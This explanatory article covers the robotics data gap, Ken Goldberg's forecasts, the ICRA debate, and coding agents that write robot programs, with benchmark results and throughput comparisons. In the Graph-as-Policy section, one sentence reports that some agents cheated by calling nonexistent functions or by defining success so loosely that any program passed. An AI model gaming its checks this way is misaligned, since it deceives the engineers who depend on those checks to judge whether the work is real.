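Waymo, his other example, is more independent. Its taxis collect data every day, and people at the company have told Goldberg that the software still contains a lot of traditional engineering. In the plenary he compared it with Tesla, which by his rough estimate has 9 billion miles of driving data, about 50 times as much as Waymo. Yet Waymo's cars often do better on measures such as how often a human has to take over. Goldberg acknowledged that Waymo also uses lidar, a laser sensor that Tesla does without, so the comparison can't show how much of Waymo's lead comes from engineering. He also considers driving an easier problem than robot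 manipulation, because a car has to avoid touching things while a robot hand has to touch them.

### How fast the gap is closing

In September 2026 Goldberg told AIhub that robotics had 10 to 100 years of data, up from an earlier figure of one year. Company figures support this. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data, collected more than 100,000 hours in a single year. *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*, a list by the data-labelling company Labellerr, gives about a million hours for its largest first-person video collection.

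| Dataset | Hours | Years | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | about 10,000 | 1.1 | Robots |
| EgoScale (February 2026) | 20,854 | 2.4 | People, first-person video |
| Ambi (by 2025) | 200,000 | 23 | Robots sorting packages |
| GEN-0 (November 2025) | 270,000 | 31 | People with recording devices |
| GEN-1 (April 2026) | over 500,000 | over 57 | People with recording devices |
| Egocentric-1M | about 1,000,000 | 114 | People, first-person video |

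The forecast of 100,000 years assumed that data collection would never speed up, but it already has. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) reported that the company was adding 10,000 hours of data a week, which is more than a year's worth. At that rate, one company would need about 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of data. If the total instead doubled every six months, it would grow from one year of data to 100,000 in a little over eight years, and from 50 years of data to 100,000 in about five and a half.

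It is hard to tell which of these is closer to the truth. Generalist's dataset nearly doubled in the five months between GEN-0 and GEN-1, but adding a steady 10,000 hours a week would have produced almost the same increase. Goldberg distrusts exponential forecasts and considers Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a microchip, a very rare exception.

But the gap could close without decades of exponential growth. If 100,000 people each recorded 2,000 hours a year, they would produce 100,000 years of data in under four and a half years. Each worker can record only eight hours of data in an eight-hour day, but a company can hire more workers.

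Paxton reached a similar conclusion for robots. He set a target of 2 trillion tokens, the size of the training set for Meta's older Llama 2. One robot would need about 6,300 years of non-stop work to collect that much, which he raised to 70,000 to allow for idle time and useless data. A fleet of 1,000 robots cuts that to 70 years. He then added ten years of simulation and ten of human video for each robot-year and multiplied the two savings, which brings the time down to 0.7 years, at a cost of around a billion dollars. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take about five years.

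The two factors of ten are the weak part of Paxton's estimate. He based them on the proportions in which other researchers had mixed their data, but those proportions don't show how much robot data the other kinds replaced. He also warns that the savings may not multiply, and that varied data is very hard to get. Generalist likewise found that data quality and diversity matter more than volume.

### The debate in Atlanta

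Goldberg organised and moderated a debate at ICRA in Atlanta in May 2025 on the motion "data will solve robotics and automation". Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the arguments in *Science Robotics* as *Data will solve robotics and automation*, on the same day as Goldberg's editorial.

MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports that Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for the data-driven approach. Rus argued that physical models work in controlled settings but break down outside them, and that no set of first principles captures a job like folding laundry. Her lab puts sensors on volunteers to record their movements, gaze and fingertip pressure while they cook. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations across several tasks, the robot began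 to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program.

Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University argued for models. Kaelbling worried about systems that work "until they suddenly don't", which is unacceptable where safety is at stake. Billard said real-world robot data is scarce and tasks vary endlessly, so scaling up without an underlying structure risks producing brittle machines. Park wanted to build in existing knowledge of force and motion from physics and biology. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favoured a hybrid, because in his examples robots trained only on raw data struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could predict.

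The two sides were closer than the motion suggests. Tedrake, arguing for data, said that robotics would probably need both approaches and that solving it might take decades. Goldberg's position is close to Garg's, and in 2026 he came to see coding agents as a new way to combine the two approaches. Paxton, who used to favour planning and modular methods, came away on the side of data. In It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, he wrote that data will solve robotics "eventually", and Goldberg thinks so too.

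### Humanoids at the end of 2026

The timing matters to Goldberg because he fears a bubble. Elon Musk has said robots will outshine human surgeons within five years. According to The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expect humanoids to operate on patients, replace factory workers or serve as butlers within a few years. Goldberg replied that this would not happen in two years, or five, "or even 10 years". People who see a robot do a backflip assume it can also clear a table, which is much harder for a robot.

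Goldberg has been right so far about the short deadlines. Musk promised a humanoid in 2021, and in September 2026 Goldberg was still hearing him promise them by the end of the year. In a panel discussion published by AIhub (2026) in November, Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin described rapid progress at RoboCup, a robot football competition. It drew 55 humanoid teams, and the robots now fall over less and need fewer people following them around. But when asked whether humanoids are the best shape for getting work done, Biswas said no. He said the case for them assumes that functioning humanoids exist, which today is "absolutely not the case".

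Some humanoids have reached factories, including Figure's at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Paxton estimated in 2025 that hundreds to low thousands existed worldwide. Pearl (2026) reported in October, in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout*, that Boston Dynamics was still only planning to manufacture humanoids on a large scale.

The evidence on manipulation supports Goldberg much less. Generalist reports that GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on tasks such as folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuums, where its previous model averaged 64%. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so a robot that kept up this pace without pausing would fold 300 an hour and fail about three times. Ambi's machines handle about 500 packages an hour and drop a few of them, so on its best tasks a learned system is already nearly as reliable as Goldberg's engineered one. But Generalist chose those tasks,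 and it says that others fall short of 99%.

Learned policies are also getting better at unfamiliar tasks, but they are far less reliable on them. In Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026), robots averaged 59% success across ten tasks after seeing a single example, and 83% after training on five minutes of data per task. At one site where Physical Intelligence's models fold laundry for customers, remote specialists still fix some of the folds. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Gemini Robotics*, a Google DeepMind roboticist who had compared the field to GPT-2 two years earlier placed it between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Models of that generation were impressive, but most valuable work still required tuning them for a narrow task.

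DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, was still treating a single folded towel as news in December, though a robot from Dyna Robotics had folded napkins for 24 hours straight the year before. Goldberg called the napkin folding the most exciting thing he had seen that year, and he especially liked that the company had made one task reliable before trying others. In December 2025 he also said that we would never see a demonstration of a robot buttoning a shirt, though his own lab was working on it. That prediction looks open to doubt, because Generalist had included buttoning in a set of clothes-handling tasks a month earlier, but it reported prediction errors for them, not success rates.

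His ten-year forecast therefore looks much shakier than his two-year one. It is also narrower than it sounds. He expects that within the next decade robots will pick up clothes and toys around the house, but he doubts they will be able to do everything a person's hands can do.

The backlash Goldberg expects has not come either. He thinks it will follow the usual hype cycle, in which disappointed investors abandon a whole field, including the parts that work, and he cites the internet companies that went bankrupt around 2000. In September 2026 he told AIhub that he had never seen robotics more energised. He also acknowledged that someone might make a breakthrough and "suddenly everything starts working", and called his own approach a backup plan in case nobody does.

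## Coding agents that program robots, 2026

The slow part of Goldberg's backup plan is writing and tuning a program for each narrow job, which has to happen before a robot can earn money and collect data. Since late 2025 Goldberg has thought language models can do much of this work. He told AIhub that his student Max Fu and colleagues at NVIDIA had noticed how good the newest models were at programming, and that this was "exactly the missing link I'd been looking for".

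In Code-as-Policy, a language model writes the program that controls the robot. Jacky Liang, another former student of Goldberg's, led the first paper on it at Google in 2022, but the models of the time programmed too poorly for the idea to take off. A good coding model can write a program that combines an engineered routine, such as one that calculates joint angles, with a trained network that picks out an object in a photograph.

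Goldberg argued for such combined programs on 2 June 2026 in a plenary at ICRA in Vienna, "A Tale of Two Cultures: Can Agentic Coding Close the Gap?" Agentic coding means having a model write, run and fix code over many steps with little supervision. The abstract in ICRA's *Plenary Sessions* (2026) presents it as a way to get reliable robots into production and start the data flywheel, not as a substitute for data. By September all his students were working on agentic robotics, and he told AIhub that it was "the biggest thing since the internet".

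### How an agent writes and corrects robot code

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), published in March, reports the group's first large test. The agent receives a task in words and a list of functions it may call. Some functions find objects in camera images and others move the arm. It writes a Python program, which the simulator or robot runs to the end. The agent then reads the program's output, including any error messages, and writes another program to continue the task. Nobody resets the scene between programs, so if the first one knocks a cube over, the next has to deal with the fallen cube.

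The team tested 12 models on 7 core tasks in simulation, from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms, with 100 trials of each task in each setting. Seven authors, each with at least two years of robot programming experience, wrote reference programs using the same functions. These programs succeeded 88.5% of the time, and no model matched that rate in a single attempt. The comparison favored the people because they had debugged their programs first.

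In the easier settings, the functions included human-made building blocks, single commands that bundle the perception, geometry and movement for a whole step. Success fell when the team replaced these with the basic functions underneath, and program crashes explain only part of the drop. Earlier Code-as-Policy systems therefore probably owed much of their success to the people who wrote the building blocks.

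Letting the agents read their programs' output and try again helped most models. Showing them a new camera image after each attempt led to worse results than text alone. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because models rarely train on code together with pictures of what the code did to physical objects. The agents did better when a second model described the scene in words and then, after each attempt, reported what had changed and whether the task was finished.

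The team's own agent combined these descriptions with nine functions saved from earlier successful programs, and merged several candidate programs into one at each step. Using only basic functions, it matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. But on a harder set of tasks, in which objects swapped places or the instruction named a different object, it succeeded only 12% to 26% of the time. π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, did somewhat better on average when objects swapped places. When the instruction changed, π0.5 succeeded at most 1% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for the agent.

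### Graph-as-Policy and variational automation

Longer tasks caused new problems, since even putting groceries in a basket takes a lot of code. Goldberg said the models would start thrashing, fixing one thing and breaking another. Some agents also cheated by calling functions that didn't exist or by defining success so loosely that any program would pass. He compares the agents to wild horses that need a "harness", his term for the prompts and constraints that keep a model on task. His student Eric Chen suggested dividing the program into a graph so that each agent could work on only one part.

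*GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, July 2026) describes the resulting system, Graph-as-Policy. Each node of the graph does one thing, such as locating a pan, planning a grasp or moving the arm. The links between nodes pass results along or determine the next step, for example, retrying a failed grasp. One agent divides the job into stages and assigns each stage to another agent, which builds it from a library of 51 skills. Software checks the connections for errors before the robot moves.

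The system next tests the job in simulation. It creates many versions of the scene with the objects in different places, runs the graph on all of them and looks for the causes of failures. The agents can change a setting, rewire the graph or swap one skill for another, and they discard any change that lowers the success rate or slows the robot on 100 new scenes. The first graph for making popcorn succeeded 33% of the time, mostly because the gripper missed the pan. After the agents changed the grasping skill and aimed it at the handle, the success rate rose to 94%. This stage took up to two and a half hours, and the finished graph runs without the agents.

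Chen and colleagues designed the system for what they call variational automation, in which a robot repeats one job indefinitely with objects that vary in shape and position. Goldberg's example in the plenary, according to Robohub's *Reflections from ICRA 2026* (2026), was picking up bags at Ambi. Fixed automation, such as spot welding, repeats identical motions, while a general-purpose household robot would face new jobs in new places. Variational automation is easier than household work because engineers know a lot in advance. Graph-as-Policy assumes that the work area, robot and cameras stay the same, and that someone has supplied a 3D model of every object and its range of possible positions.

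The main baseline in the tests was TiPToP, which combines a vision-language model with classical motion planning. The comparison on simulated grocery tasks also included CaP-X and two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and MolmoAct2.

| Benchmark | Setting | Graph-as-Policy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery orders, all variations combined | Simulation | 97% | 10% to 24% (four systems) |
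| Packing groceries, varied positions | Simulation | 98% of items | 1% to 46% (four systems) |
| Making popcorn | Simulation | 94% | 0% (TiPToP) |
| Washing crates | Simulation | 95% | 99% (a human expert's program) |
| Grocery orders | Real robot | 25 of 25 | 8 of 25 (TiPToP) |
| Packing groceries | Real robot | 28 of 30 items | 10 of 30 (TiPToP) |
| Making popcorn | Real robot | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 (TiPToP) |
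| Inserting USB-C cables | Real robot | 121 of 130 | None |

Most of these comparisons overstate Graph-as-Policy's advantage. CaP-X received only a picture and an instruction, which the team acknowledges was unfair. The two vision-language-action models had trained on scenes where the objects hardly moved, and MolmoAct2 still scored 90% when each object shifted only within a 20 cm square. When the team gave TiPToP the perception and grasping skills that Graph-as-Policy uses, TiPToP's success on simulated grocery orders rose from 24% to 53%, so part of the advantage came from the skill library rather than the graph. The crate-washing test is the most informative because it compared the agents' program with one that an expert had written by hand for the same job. The expert's program failed twice in 150 trials and the agents' failed seven times.

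The team also removed the graph and had one model write an ordinary script, and success on the grocery tasks fell to zero. But these tests used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. A stronger one might succeed without a graph.

### Tests with stronger models

*TAMPAgent* (Mishra, Degirmenci and colleagues, 2026) compares three systems that give GPT-6 Astra the same tools. A simulated mobile robot had to find an apple in an unfamiliar kitchen and put it on a plate, sometimes after opening a fridge or moving a cup. Graph-as-Policy succeeded in 61.1% of episodes and plain Code-as-Policy in 57.2%, a difference of seven episodes in 180. The team's own system, which checks before each movement that the grasp, path and placement are geometrically possible, succeeded in 77.2%. In a three-room home, all three systems succeeded in 14 of 15 episodes. With a strong model, the graph added little,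 and the larger gain came from classical planning, which is a form of good old-fashioned engineering.

In September, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) went further in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* by doing without a fixed program. Their agent, also GPT-6 Astra, directs the robot throughout each task. It requests a camera image, writes code to calculate where the arm should go, moves the arm, checks the result and chooses the next step. An ordinary controller converts each target position into joint movements. The model had no training for these tasks, though for assembly and towel folding it received a video of a person doing the task.

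The agent succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task configurations. The eighth, folding both ends of a towel at once, worked in three of five trials. The agent flipped six dice to a requested number in all ten trials, and built a pyramid and a pair of towers from pictures without a failure. It threw an object at a target successfully nine times out of ten. In one assembly run, a tube fell over when the gripper released it, so the agent picked it up again at a 15-degree tilt and set it upright.

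On two assembly tasks and the pyramid, the agent succeeded in 23 of 25 real trials and Graph-as-Policy in none. In simulation, Graph-as-Policy had succeeded in only 12 of 75 trials. Sometimes its motion solver found no solution or its perception missed an object, and the graphs had few ways to recover. ASPIRE, another system Goldberg co-authored, succeeded in 70 of 75 simulated trials but only 3 of 25 real ones.

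Jia and colleagues adapted both rivals to their own robot, and their agent could retry for up to two hours. Even so, the setup is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The tasks involved known objects in varied positions on a fixed table, which is close to the setting Graph-as-Policy was built for.

Fixed programs can still work if the agent develops them on the real robot. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), the ACE-CaP Team had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs for eight tasks, including packing shoes and uncapping a bottle. The agent could ask a person to guide the robot's arms through a movement or use a simulator to answer specific questions. The team then froze the programs, which succeeded in 221 of 240 real-world trials.

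The team ran separate experiments on plugging in a charger to see which kind of help mattered. Demonstrations on request led to 26 successes in 30 trials, compared with 16 for demonstrations given at the start. This fits the experience of Goldberg's lab with robots that call a supervisor only when they need one. A program refined entirely in simulation never succeeded, probably because real camera images were messier than simulated ones. Each result comes from a single development run, so the differences could be partly due to luck.

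Goldberg's group has also begun using real failures to correct its simulations. In *AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能*, 张 (2026) describes a robot that had to wipe ink off a metal rod with a sponge. GPT-6 Astra built a simulation of the job from a video in under an hour. In one test, the robot pushed the rod over because the program's estimate of the rod's weight was wrong. GPT-6 Astra used the video of that failure to correct both the simulation and the program.

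### What the agents get wrong

In November Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the process more systematically in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*. The study, also from Goldberg's group, covers nine simulated tasks, 631 configurations and about 28,000 runs. In the comparison of models, each agent wrote programs for five of the tasks and revised them twice after seeing the results.

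Human-written programs averaged 82%. Claude Opus 5, at its "high" effort setting, started at 41% and reached 81% after two revisions. GPT-6 Astra improved only from 43% to 48%, although it had controlled a real arm well in September. The tasks were different, and writing a program that must work unattended may also require different skills from reacting to each new image.

The near tie with people is less impressive because the agents again depended on human-made building blocks, in this case skills that experts had written for these tasks. Results also varied widely by task. Most agents beat the human program's 47% at routing cables, but none got above 60% at packing syringes, where the human program scored 90%.

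In the syringe task, the robot had to get a 150 mm syringe through a 55 mm opening without hitting anything. Without the expert skills, 17 of the agents' 19 first programs carried the syringe flat over the opening or dropped it there. The agents often noticed the error and added height or extra retries. The human had written a collision model that treated the syringe as part of the moving arm, but none of the agents did.

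More detailed feedback roughly doubled the average score of the agents' revised programs, from 25% when agents learned only how each run had ended to 52% when they learned what every skill had done along the way. In a task where the robot had to hang up a wrench, the agent kept rewriting the final reach, when the mistake was an earlier estimate of where the wrench's ring was. Agents also did better when the feedback gave positions relative to the objects instead of the room, although both versions described the same scene. As with the images in CaP-X, they had the information they needed but often couldn't interpret it.

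### Do general agents get round the data gap?

Coding agents partly get around the robot data gap for slow and careful work. A robot arm controlled by GPT-6 Astra assembled parts, built towers and folded towels without any robot data for those tasks. The model, which was trained for general use, supplied the knowledge, and engineered software controlled the joints. This is evidence that a robot doesn't need anything like 100,000 years of robot data before it can attempt many kinds of task. It also goes beyond Goldberg's plan, in which agents write programs for one narrow job at a time.

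But robot data still improves results. In *MobiAgent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested systems on long household chores in simulation, where CaP-X succeeded 5% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 7.5%. Their own system started from π0.5, trained repeatedly on recordings of its own attempts and reached 27.5%. On a real robot, the same process raised the success rate from 32.5% to 57.5%. This is a small example of the data flywheel Goldberg recommends.

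Agents could also supply training data. Jia and colleagues trained a small open model on 5,658 successful simulated runs by GPT-6 Astra. On one simulated benchmark, the small model's success rate rose from 0.8% to 57.5%, while GPT-6 Astra achieved 70.6%. If this also works on real robots, a slow and expensive agent could be used to train a cheaper one.

### Throughput

Industry judges a robot by throughput, the number of successful operations per hour, which is the success rate divided by the cycle time. Agent as Policy took 37.9 minutes on average to flip six dice, or about 1.6 jobs an hour. A faster version, which groups several actions before calling the model again, took 17.1 minutes, or about 3.5 jobs an hour. Both versions succeeded every time. Chen and colleagues give the industry standard as 500 units an hour, or about seven seconds each. Each job involved six dice, so counting single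 objects is a fairer comparison.

| System and task (real robots) | Seconds per object | Successes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Agent as Policy, flipping dice | 379 | 9.5 |
| Agent as Policy, faster version | 171 | 21 |
| Agent as Policy, packing four objects | 103 | 35 |
| Graph-as-Policy, picking and placing groceries | 67 | 54 |
| ACE-CaP-0, turning a parcel | 58 | 58 |
| Industry standard | 7 | 500 |

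Turning a die to a chosen face is harder than dropping a package into a bin. Packing objects is closer to commercial sorting, and the agent was about 14 times too slow at that task. Its model fees were $2.49 for four objects. At 500 objects an hour, each robot would cost more than $300 an hour in fees.

Faster models will help, because most of the time goes on planning and reasoning, which took 68% of one 48.6-minute assembly run. But the robot's movements took 23.5%, or over 11 minutes, so the robot would still be slow even if planning and reasoning were instant. The frozen programs avoid most of the planning and reasoning delay. In simulation, rehearsal raised Graph-as-Policy from 50 to 124 grocery orders an hour without lowering its success rate. That is still a quarter of the industry standard, and Chen and colleagues say it is not yet reliable enough for industry either.

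For now, agents are more useful to industry as engineers than as operators. 张 reports that Ambi uses them to analyse its sorting data and update its robots' behaviour. In tests the updates let each robot sort more than 15,000 extra parcels a year, and Ambi has installed them on about 30% of its American fleet. A machine that sorts 500 parcels an hour handles about a million a year on a single shift and 4.4 million running nonstop, so the gain is somewhere between 0.3% and 1.5%. That is small, but these machines already work at commercial speed.
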